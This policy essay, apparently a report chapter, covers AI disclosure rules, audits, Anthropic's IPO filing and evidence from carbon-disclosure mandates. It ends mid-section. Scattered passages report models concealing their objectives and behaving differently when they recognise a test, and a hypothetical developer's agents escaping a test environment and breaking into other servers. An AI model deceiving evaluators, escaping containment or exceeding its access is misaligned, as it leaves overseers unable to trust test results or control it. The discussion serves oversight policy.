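*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a July draft from Partnership on AI, rates how much each audience uses each of eight kinds of report. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. A "primary" rating means that the audience uses the report widely, "relevant" means that it often uses the report but others are the main users, and "limited" means that some of its members may use it.

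| Report | Investors | Regulators | Business customers and developers | Insurers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filings | Primary | Primary | Limited | Primary | Limited |
| Model and system cards | Relevant | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |
| Incident reports | Limited | Primary | Primary | Primary | Primary |

The ratings are the Partnership's own analysis, not survey results. They suggest that investors are the main readers of financial documents but not of documents about how a model behaves. The last row is also too optimistic for California, where critical safety incident reports go to the state in confidence, so customers and insurers can't see or use them.

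Regulators have the most power over frontier risks. The EU's AI Office reads unredacted frameworks, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists have done much of the public scrutiny so far, including the comparison that led to the first complaint under SB 53. But unlike investors and customers, they can't sell shares or cancel contracts, so they depend on others to act on what they find.

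Business customers can cancel their contracts. A bank that wants to use a model from Quill, the invented AI developer, to detect fraud will read the system card closely, but mostly to learn how often the model makes mistakes in that job. A model that catches fraud very well is still a good product for the bank even if it also helps novices make a biological weapon.

Insurers have a more direct interest in accidents because they pay for them. An insurer could lower Quill's premium if it stored its model weights securely, much as it could lower Norrby's if it built a flood wall. But this works only for losses that insurers are willing to cover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. If Quill's policy pays out at most $500 million, the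 insurer has little financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Shareholders became a more plausible audience for the reports when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had been listed for years, but AI is only part of their business.

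A company that sells shares to the US public must first tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is a poor guide to danger, though, since the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400 words.

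Some of the warnings concern matters that SB 53 also covers. Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention. It also describes a risk inside the company, where its models write a growing share of the code and do more and more of the research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into later models. California's law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of such internal risks, but the public can't read those summaries.

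Readers disagreed about how frank this was. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. Both can be right, because the filing is alarming for a prospectus but mild compared with the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

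Lawyers who draft a prospectus also have a reason to list everything that might happen and little reason to say how likely it is, because a company that has warned about a risk is in a better position if investors later sue. The risk factors therefore mostly describe possibilities rather than test results like those in Anthropic's system cards.

The listing also brings continuing duties. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that a listed company files an annual report (10-K), quarterly reports, and an 8-K within four business days of certain important events. Many of these duties depend on whether information is material. US courts ask whether a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and for an uncertain event they weigh both its probability and its size.

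This test sometimes requires a report when SB 53 does not. Suppose Quill is listed and hackers steal the weights of its best model. A competitor could now sell a copy, so the theft is probably material, and a 2023 SEC rule would require Quill to report it within four business days of concluding that it is. SB 53 would require a report only if the theft caused death or injury. Suppose instead that Quill's own agents escape during a test and break into another company's servers. If no customer leaves and the victim doesn't sue, Quill may decide that investors don't need to know.

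Investors can also sue over a misleading prospectus themselves, while only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's civil penalties.

### How little the shareholders can do

Anthropic's shareholders have much less influence than Norrby's. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. On other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, an entity owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes. Even if a pension fund read the risk factors and persuaded every other shareholder to back a more cautious board, the founders could still outvote them. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that the company warns that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

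Under this arrangement, shareholders will rarely hold Anthropic to account by voting. That isn't necessarily bad for safety, since shareholders with more votes might well use them to demand faster releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

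Investors can still sell, or refuse to buy when Anthropic next needs money. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company had about $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. It could ignore nervous investors for a while, but probably not indefinitely.

### Three templates for AI disclosure

A year before the listing, Strauss and colleagues argued in a policy brief published by the Social Science Research Council, a US non-profit, that investors were learning too little about AI. They drew on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. About two-thirds of the filings that a language model could classify were positive in tone. Most concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, and few dealt with safety. The longer annual reports were not much better. More than half of the 500 largest US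 companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 reports, but often in boilerplate.

The brief proposes that the SEC copy its approach to cybersecurity. It would first issue guidance on which AI events are material. It would then add a heading for AI incidents to the 8-K and a 10-K section on how the company uses AI, who oversees it and which outside models the company depends on. Companies would add machine-readable tags to these disclosures so that analysts could compare them across companies.

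Companies would have to report an incident only if it had a meaningful effect on the business. Strauss and colleagues prefer this standard to rules based on technical thresholds because boards and courts already understand it. If Quill were listed, it would have to report a three-day outage that drove customers away. It would not have to report a test showing that its new model can break into a company's network, at least until the result affected sales or costs. Under SB 53, by contrast, Quill would not have to report the outage, but its transparency report would have to include a summary of the test.

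The brief also proposed bringing large private companies into the system. Since 2012, US law has let a company have up to 2,000 shareholders, rather than 500, before it must report publicly. Employees paid in shares don't count toward that limit, and a fund that pools money from hundreds of people can count as one shareholder. Anthropic has since entered the system by choice, but a developer that stays private avoids it. The SEC is repealing its climate rule, so it seems unlikely to write AI rules soon.

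The Partnership on AI's draft needs no new law. It has ten disclosures, one fewer than the TCFD, under four headings that closely match the TCFD's pillars. It covers any company that develops or uses AI, from a hospital to a frontier developer. The draft points out that none of the main sustainability standards has a topic for AI, but companies must still report on AI where it is material. For example, if Norrby used AI to screen job applicants and were still covered by the EU directive, it might have to write its own disclosure about this. The draft suggests including details such as the share of revenue from high-risk uses, who is liable when a system fails and which board members are responsible.

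Metrics are the weakest part of the Partnership's draft, as the Partnership more or less admits. It says that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many effects of AI don't suit numerical measurement, so companies should use their judgment about what to publish. The TCFD, by contrast, could ask for tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Partnership also lacks a sponsor like the Financial Stability Board, and it doesn't ask in its draft for an outside check of the disclosures themselves.

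A third template has official backing but is meant for different readers. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed the Hiroshima Process principles for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, hosts a voluntary reporting framework based on them, which launched in February 2025. Companies answer common questions on topics such as testing, incident handling and accountability. *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* says that 20 organisations in seven countries reported in the first year, and it presents governments, developers and companies that deploy AI as the users of the information.

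Twenty is far fewer than the TCFD's more than 4,800 supporters, although those supporters had six years to sign up and many never made most of the disclosures. The same article says the reports are comparable and repeatable, and compares them with large banks' risk disclosures. Common questions help, but readers couldn't compare the transition plans in Europe's first sustainability reports, even though those reports had common headings.

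### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Any disclosure aimed at investors faces the objection that the worst harm from AI would fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company that caused it. Suppose an AI company is worth $10 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $10 million a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. An investor could reasonably ignore a risk of that size, and their calculation would leave out 95% of the expected damage.

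Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company's prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. With the charity Oxfam, he keeps a register of 103 AI risks that tries to identify who was harmed by each. He found that the prospectus mentioned people relying too much on AI only once, and never mentioned workers losing their skills through using it. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would amount to applying double materiality to one company. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, already requires public benefit corporations to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect.

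The usual reply is that harm to outsiders eventually reaches investors, because victims sue, governments pass stricter laws and customers leave. Chakravorti argues that the costs he lists matter to future shareholders, and the Partnership on AI describes the two kinds of materiality as interconnected. Anthropic's filing gives the reply some support, because it discusses bioweapons and rogue agents even though it only had to protect investors.

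That argument is much better for harms that are common and moderate than for catastrophes. If Quill's model gave a thousand customers bad medical advice, lawsuits could make Quill pay for much of the damage, and investors would want to know about the problem early. After a $200 billion accident, Quill would have far too little left to pay. Armour and colleagues made an argument about climate change that works better for catastrophes, which is that index funds lose when one company damages the rest. But an index fund has few ways to put pressure on a company like Anthropic, since it can't outvote the founders and usually can't sell while the shares remain in its index.

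### What an outside check involves

Whoever reads a report needs some reason to believe it. In climate reporting that reason is assurance, which comes in two strengths.

Suppose Norrby reports 20,000 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions but has forgotten a furnace that runs on a separate gas contract and emits 1,500 tonnes. Under limited assurance, an outside firm asks the staff how they arrived at the figure, checks the arithmetic and compares the total with last year's. Norrby forgot the furnace last year too, so nothing looks odd. The firm truthfully writes that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong.

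Under reasonable assurance, the firm has to gather enough evidence to say positively that the figure is right. It might walk through the factory, match every furnace to a gas contract and recalculate the total from the meter readings. It would probably find the missing furnace, and Norrby would have to correct its figure to 21,500 tonnes to get a clean opinion. The firm doesn't judge whether 21,500 tonnes is too much under either type of assurance.

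The laws differ in which level they require, and for what.

| Law or code | What an outsider must check | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 253 | Scope 1 and 2 emissions: limited assurance from 2026, reasonable from 2030. Scope 3: limited from 2030 | The state waived the check for the first reports |
| EU, CSRD | The whole sustainability report: limited assurance | In 2026 the EU dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance |
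| California, SB 53 | Nothing | Legislators removed a yearly audit from a draft |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nothing | Legislators removed a yearly audit from an early draft |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | None |
| EU Code of Practice | The model, before release, with exceptions | None |

The EU originally planned for the Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, a stricter check, by October 2028 if it found this feasible. Prometeia's cost study found that the outside check already made up about half of what larger companies spent on their first report, which helps explain why legislators dropped the plan. California now has the stricter plan, but it applies to a few emissions figures, while a European assurer must check a document of a hundred pages or more that includes the company's own judgments about what is material.

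### What "audit" could mean for an AI developer

An assurer of emissions figures has one main job, but an audit of an AI developer could mean checking that a published report is accurate, that the company followed its framework, or that a model is safe enough to release. An auditor could confirm that Quill's transparency report is accurate and that Quill followed its framework, but still think the framework is far too weak.

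SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 kept an audit requirement but delayed it until 2030. Of the three state laws, only Illinois's includes an audit requirement.

The EU's Code of Practice has outsiders evaluate the model itself, normally before its release. That timing is more useful than a yearly audit's, because Quill could easily release three models between audits, and the auditor would then be examining decisions that nobody can reverse. But an evaluator who spends two weeks testing a model's hacking abilities won't learn whether Quill's staff followed the rest of the framework.

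### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about the people who do such checks. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026) has the Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organizations", which have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to assess them. The agency must also convene working groups to identify standards. Each designated organization reports annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

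An early, more ambitious version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff could show otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators removed the presumption, which removed the danger of developers seeking lenient certifiers but also most of the incentive to get certified.

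The California Legislature's *AB 1405* (2026) regulates AI auditors. By January 2029 a state agency must set up a public registry, and after that nobody may sell a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems that is needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so it's unclear how many would meet this definition. If Quill chose to hire a firm in 2029 to check whether its controls satisfied SB 53, the firm might have to register.

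California is thus regulating auditors before creating much work for them. This sequence makes some sense, because if the state had required audits from 2027, developers would have had to hire whoever was available, and no one could have said what a good audit looked like. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26*. The agency must now publish the criteria for verification bodies by May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required, and set up the registry by December 2027. In the same order, Newsom also asked for advice on whether to make verification compulsory.

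The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both bills because they would create a Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them.

### No agreed yardstick

The industry group's objection touches on the main difficulty, that auditors need a standard to audit against. Norrby's assurer can consult the GHG Protocol on how to treat a leased lorry. The California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, as archived in AGORA, directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model", but few such standards exist for frontier risks.

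Suppose Quill's testers give a new model ten attempts to break into a copy of a company network, with plain instructions, and it fails every time. An auditor repeats the test with better tools and more computing time, and the model succeeds four times. Under Quill's framework, the model crosses the threshold if it "can" break in without human help, with no further detail. The auditor thinks it can, Quill replies that no ordinary user would put in that much effort, and neither has a standard for deciding who is right. METR and SaferAI had the same problem when they compared the voluntary frameworks.

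An auditor can avoid the problem by checking only whether a developer followed its own framework. This is useful when the framework is specific, but a clean audit might make a vague framework look respectable.

### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

Norrby chooses and pays its own assurer, so climate reporting already has a problem with independence. But a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and would lose little income if one left. The EU's safety chapter was drafted in the expectation that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. An AI evaluator with five clients of similar size would lose a fifth of its income if it annoyed one of them enough to leave.

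AB 1405 forbids auditors from auditing a company if they have a financial or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. Under the final text, an auditor who finishes at Quill on Friday could apparently start work there on Monday. A long waiting period would discourage people from becoming auditors, which is a problem in a field with so few experts, but a few months might have been a reasonable compromise.

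Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules, because the state's accountancy board already regulates them. This could help large accounting firms enter the field. They know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but they would have to hire people who can test a model.

There is a similar concern about the verification bodies. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies in the bill's early version. An expert group may sincerely want good rules and also expect to earn money under them, and the agency will have to keep this in mind when deciding whom to consult about the criteria.

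How much outsiders can check depends partly on the access a developer allows. Someone who can only send questions to Quill's public model can't see how it behaves without safeguards, or what it did during the month when only Quill's engineers used it. The EU's Code gives some researchers deeper access after a release. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept evaluators who work inside it, whatever its competitors do. These evaluators would see far more than outsiders, including models that the public may never use, but they might come to depend on the goodwill of the people they are evaluating.

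Even full access may not be enough to verify a model's test results. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Norrby's gas meter gives the same reading whether or not an assurer is watching. But an auditor who reads a reassuring test result from Quill has to find out whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, which even Quill's own researchers may not know.

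## Does making disclosure mandatory change what companies do?

A company can publish an accurate, audited report without changing how it operates. Researchers have tested whether reporting laws change what companies do, mostly by tracking greenhouse gas emissions before and after a law takes effect. Three of the main studies found that emissions or emission rates fell by 7% to 8% at the companies or sites the law covered. But one of those reductions faded within a few years, and increases at exempt sites offset another.

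### How researchers isolate a law's effect

Suppose a country makes its manufacturers publish their emissions, and over the next three years the average manufacturer's emissions fall 12%, from 100,000 tonnes to 88,000. The law may not have caused all of that fall. Natural gas might have become cheaper than coal, for example, so many factories would have switched anyway. Researchers therefore compare these manufacturers with similar ones in a neighbouring country without such a law. If average emissions there fell 5%, from 200,000 tonnes to 190,000, the estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes, 7 percentage points.

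Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, but the method assumes that without the law both would have changed by the same percentage. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups changed at similar rates in the years before the law. They can still get the wrong answer if something else, such as a new carbon tax, affects only one of the countries at the same time as the law.

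### Cuts in the UK and the United States

In 2013 the UK began requiring its listed companies to state their total Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies from eleven other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. Its emissions figures come from the EU's carbon market, which requires large industrial sites to report emissions that outside verifiers have checked. Companies had to measure these emissions in much the same way before and after the UK law, so a change in accounting is unlikely to explain the study's result.

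The UK companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell relative to sales and production costs, so the drop wasn't just due to lower output, and their profit margins did not change significantly. The gap opened as soon as the law applied and held into the following year, but then the two groups converged again. The UK companies may have made cheap improvements that the others made a little later, or managers may have cared less about the figure once it was no longer new.

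The study counts only direct emissions from sites in Europe. If a UK company shut down its own gas generator and bought electricity instead, its measured emissions would fall even if the power station burned as much gas. The same law introduced other environmental and social reporting, which might have contributed to the cuts.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, by the accounting scholar Sorabh Tomar, covers far more sites. It uses 14,713 yearly records from 2010 to 2013 to compare US industrial facilities with Canadian ones, whose emissions were already public. Emissions at the US facilities fell 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. The estimate is fairly rough, since the data are also compatible with a fall of about 2% or about 14%.

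Cheap shale gas could also explain the fall in American emissions in those years, so Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices and for trends in each industry. He also checked whether companies had moved production abroad, and found that the cuts were concentrated in industries where this is difficult, such as cement.

The programme's timetable helped Tomar separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. Facilities had to measure their emissions from 2010, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar used the facilities' records of carbon monoxide, another gas that burning fuel produces, to estimate their emissions before 2010. He found no significant fall during the two years of private reporting. His estimate for those years ranges from a fall of about 3% to a rise of 11%, so measurement alone may have had a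 small effect.

### Moving public data to where investors look

American mines offer a cleaner test of publicity, because their safety records were already public. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the SEC to repeat those records in their financial reports, so it changed only how prominent the records were. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered.

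In an early version of their study, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues estimated the effect at about 11% fewer injuries and 11% fewer citations, which inspectors issue for violations. Productivity seems to have fallen too, which suggests the extra safety cost the owners something. Share prices reacted to news of citations, and repeating the records in financial reports appears to have made investors more aware of them.

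The UK study supports the same conclusion. The EU already published emissions for each site, so the UK law mainly saved readers from having to find out who owned each site and add up the figures. These results strengthen the case for reporting AI incidents in securities filings, even if a developer has already described them on its own website.

However, disclosure is more likely to change what companies do about mine accidents than about carbon emissions. The victims of mine accidents are the company's own workers, and local newspapers will probably report their injuries. The harm from carbon dioxide spreads across the whole world, so no particular community has much reason to single out one factory.

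### Emissions that moved and reports that never came

The EPA's programme covers only sites that emit more than 25,000 tonnes a year. According to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), a summary of research on US power plants from 2004 to 2018, emission rates fell by 7% at covered plants. But companies that also owned plants below the threshold appear to have shifted production to them, and emission rates there rose by 25% to 56%.

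In a later version of this research, in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the reduction disappears when measured across the whole company. Tomar excluded power plants, so his result and theirs can both be right. But his main estimate also comes from individual sites, so it could reflect emissions that were moved within a company rather than cut.

*Under Pressure?* (2022) also looks at whole companies. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies under the EPA's programme improved their carbon intensity, meaning emissions relative to the size of the business, more than other companies did, but their absolute emissions did not fall by more. For example, a company that grows by 10% while cutting its carbon intensity by 8% emits slightly more overall.

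A mandate can also fail because companies ignore it. Since 2012 France has required every company with more than 500 employees to publish a carbon report every few years, with a plan for reducing emissions. *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure* (Bourveau, Garel and Romec, 2024) looked for reports from 2,124 private companies between 2014 and 2021. Only 53% had filed even one, and companies in carbon-intensive industries were less likely to file. The fine for not reporting was at first €1,500, and the paper found no sign that the authorities actively enforced the law.

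Nearly all the companies that filed set a target for Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but about three-quarters of their plans for Scope 1 contained no numbers. Companies that promised larger cuts tended to make larger cuts. Bourveau and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because they could follow only companies that had filed at least twice, and those were probably the most committed.

Lenders may have given high emitters in France another reason not to file. Banque de France (2026) found that companies reporting high emissions paid about 0.5 percentage points more for their financing a year later than companies that had published nothing, while companies reporting low emissions paid about 0.5 points less. On €20 million of debt, half a point is €100,000 a year, twice the maximum fine for a first offence, which France raised to €50,000 in 2023. The comparison isn't perfect, since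 companies in effect chose whether to file, but it does suggest that lenders read the reports.

Tan, Luo and Su reported a more positive result in a 2026 conference paper on mandates in many countries. They found that mandates reduced Scope 3 emissions as well as Scopes 1 and 2, which suggests that companies had not just pushed emissions onto their suppliers. The size of the effect depended on national conditions. Self-reported figures need some caution, though. According to Harvard Kennedy School, the business scholars Lauren Cohen, Ethan Rouen and Kunal Sachdeva found that 74% of S&P 500 companies revised their emissions data at least once between 2010 and 2020. Most revisions raised earlier totals, so the newest figure in a series may be too low and make emissions appear to fall.

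The evidence suggests that mandatory disclosure has a modest effect on whatever the law requires companies to disclose, provided they actually report it. The evidence that it reduces total emissions, or keeps them down, is much weaker.

### Which kind of pressure works

Comparison with peers is the explanation with the best direct evidence. When the EPA published the 2010 figures in January 2012, managers could see for the first time how their facilities compared with others in the same industry and state. Tomar found that facilities with relatively high carbon intensity in the 2010 data made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 data, which existed but were not yet public, did not predict the cuts. If managers had been acting on private knowledge of their own facilities, the 2011 data should have predicted the cuts better than the 2010 data.

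The gap between high and low emitters in the same industry also narrowed by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure. Facilities cut emissions more if their owners regularly looked up competitors' financial filings, though this result is less certain.

The level of detail probably mattered. The EPA publishes data on individual boilers and furnaces, so an engineer can see which fuel a competitor burns in the same type of equipment. A company-wide total in an annual report would show that a competitor emits less, but not how. Common definitions matter for the same reason. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting*, a literature review that Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2021) sent to the SEC, covers reporting standards as well as the duty to report. According to the summary published by ECGI, reports vary so much without agreed standards that readers struggle to use them.

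The evidence on investors is mixed. Tomar found that the share prices of high and low emitters moved similarly around the first publication. Investors may pay less attention to a government website than to a financial report. But in the power plant study, emissions fell by 10% at plants owned by listed companies and by 11% at those owned by S&P 500 companies, which fits with pressure from shareholders. In a post for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Tomar (2023) accepted that the SEC's proposed climate rule could reduce emissions in ways he had not studied.

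Some companies also seem to have cut emissions to head off new laws, since emissions fell by about 5% more at facilities in states whose senators tended to vote for climate bills. If so, a disclosure mandate may lose some of its effect once companies stop expecting stricter laws.

If the EPA goes ahead with its proposal to end most of the programme, emissions might rise again once nobody publishes them, but researchers would lose the data they need to find out.

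### Would the same pressures work on AI developers?

Frontier developers are few, compete directly and presumably read one another's system cards, so comparison with peers could strongly influence what they do. But it might not always make them more careful. A factory that copies a cleaner competitor often saves fuel, whereas Quill, the invented AI developer, may lose sales or release its model later if it copies a competitor's stricter safeguards. If Quill learns that its competitors test less than it does, it may decide to test less too. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its commitment to pause training.

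To compare themselves with one another, developers also need to see one another's information. Under SB 53, they send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to the state in confidence, much as American factories reported their emissions privately to the EPA in 2010 and 2011. Tomar found no significant emissions cuts in that period. The analogy isn't exact, though, because a state can investigate what developers report.

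*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to share the information without publishing it. Developers would report commercially sensitive details of their models only to government. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that contribute their own. Quill could then learn how a competitor's model had escaped a test environment and check its own model, but only if it also shared its own information.

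Lawsuits might add pressure that the emissions studies don't measure. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is common. It cites a 1932 ruling against a tugboat owner who had not fitted a working radio receiver, at a time when few owners did so. If several developers publish a safeguard that Quill has not adopted, someone injured by Quill's model could use those documents to argue that the safeguard was practical. Quill would then have a financial reason to match its competitors' safeguards.

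### Why the effect on AI is hard to measure

A study of an AI law would have trouble choosing what to measure. Suppose Quill reports that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous biology requests and a competitor reports 95%. The competitor may have weaker safeguards, or it may have tested them with harder requests. Companies also make mistakes when they count carbon dioxide, but they can correct them because they agree on what a tonne is.

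Changes over time make the comparison even harder. A cement works in 2013 is largely the same plant as in 2010, but Quill might release three models in one year, each with new abilities, while the people trying to get around its safeguards become more skilled. The safeguards may therefore have improved even if those people succeed more often in December than in March.

The small number of developers is a further problem. Tomar's study covered thousands of facilities, so a new manager at one of them hardly affected the average. If a law covers eight developers and one hires a much better head of safety, the average could improve noticeably for a reason unrelated to the law. There is also no obvious comparison group like Canada, because SB 53 began to apply to the leading American developers on the same day.

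Finally, the laws aim to prevent events that may be very rare. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a law halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% to about 95%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked.

### What researchers could count instead

Researchers face the same problem with mine disasters, and the mine study got around it by counting injuries and citations, which are much more common. Reports of incidents and near misses might serve the same purpose for AI. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report near misses as well as actual harm. In 2024 they noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered only tangible harm from AI systems already in use.

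Incident counts can be misleading, because a developer that looks harder will find more incidents. If Quill installs better monitoring and discovers twelve escapes from its test environments instead of three, it has probably become safer. A better measure might be the share of incidents that the developer noticed before anyone else did. OpenAI did badly by that measure in July 2026, when Hugging Face detected the intrusion first.

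Safeguards are measurable too, if outsiders run the test. A research group could give the same team 40 hours to get past each new model's safeguards, using the same list of forbidden tasks. The team should also attack one older model again each time. If the team breaks the old model in 10 hours instead of 20, its skills have improved, and the researchers can allow for this when they judge the new models.

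Publication is the easiest thing to check, and the French results show it is worth checking. But a company can file everything on time and still be careless. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry that found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. A study of an AI law therefore has to cover what developers do as well as what they file.

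### What SB 53's first year can show

The public record of 2026 can show which developers published a framework, how specific it was, and whether they explained their changes to it. In 2027 the state's first annual report should add combined figures on incidents. There will be no earlier figures to compare them with, and they will exclude events below the legal threshold, such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

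We can't tell from the record what developers would have done without SB 53, so the law could have had a positive effect even if safety got worse after it took effect. For example, if competition would have reduced developers' average score on a safety checklist by 10 points in 2026, and the score fell by only 4 because of the law, SB 53 would have prevented 6 points of the decline. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the law's second month, which could suggest that SB 53 has little power to stop companies from lowering their standards, but standards might have fallen further without it.

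The starting date is also unclear. Developers knew from September 2025 that SB 53 was coming, and some may have written their earlier voluntary frameworks partly because they expected a law. Anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 would miss any improvements developers had already made, and might credit California with changes made because of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

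### A study that could measure the effect

One solution is to compare different risks within the same company. SB 53 covers help with biological weapons, for example, but not ordinary bad medical advice. For both risks, researchers could record whether each developer published a test result that an outsider could check, brought in outside testers, and met the conditions it had set for itself before every release from 2024 to 2028. Old frameworks and system cards would supply the data for 2024 and 2025, and the people scoring them should not know which year each document comes from.

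Suppose the share of releases for which developers published checkable results rose after the law from 60% to 85% for biological weapons, and from 50% to 60% for medical advice. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, 25 points minus 10, or 15 points. Anything that made a developer more open about both risks, such as a new chief executive, would cancel out.

The power plant study shows how this method could go wrong. If Quill moved its testers from medical advice to biological weapons, the figure for biological weapons would rise and the figure for medical advice would fall, and researchers using the method would attribute both changes to the law. They would also have to track the total amount of testing.

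Researchers can make a second comparison using SB 53's revenue threshold. A frontier developer whose revenue passes $500 million must meet the full duties from the following January. If several developers cross the threshold in different years and each becomes more careful just afterwards, the law is a more likely explanation than an industry-wide trend. Fast-growing companies may also improve because they can afford larger safety teams, so researchers should check whether the change comes in January or builds gradually with revenue.

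The effects of the EU's rules are harder to separate from those of California's SB 53, because the two cover many of the same risks and companies. The dates help a little, since SB 53 took effect seven months before the European Commission could enforce its rules. A sudden change in early 2026 would suggest that SB 53 was the cause, although developers may already have been preparing for European enforcement.

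With so few developers, a large difference could easily arise by chance. Researchers could check this by repeating the calculation as if the law had begun in other months, such as June 2024 or March 2025. If many of these false dates produced a 15-point gap, the real result would be weak evidence that the law had an effect.

Even a clear result would measure how carefully developers behave, not how much the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. To connect the two, researchers would need to know whether more heavily tested models went on to cause fewer serious incidents. Much of that evidence will be in the confidential reports that developers send to the state.

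## Could courts or Congress undo the AI disclosure laws?

A law that requires a company to publish information compels it to speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to censor it, and business groups have already used it to block much of California's climate reporting. AI developers could challenge AI disclosure laws on the same grounds. Congress could also override the state AI laws through preemption, whether or not they are constitutional.

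Bommasani and colleagues, who advised California on AI policy, anticipated the risk of a legal challenge. They noted that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose factual, uncontroversial information than one to disclose highly subjective information.

### Three tests for compelled speech

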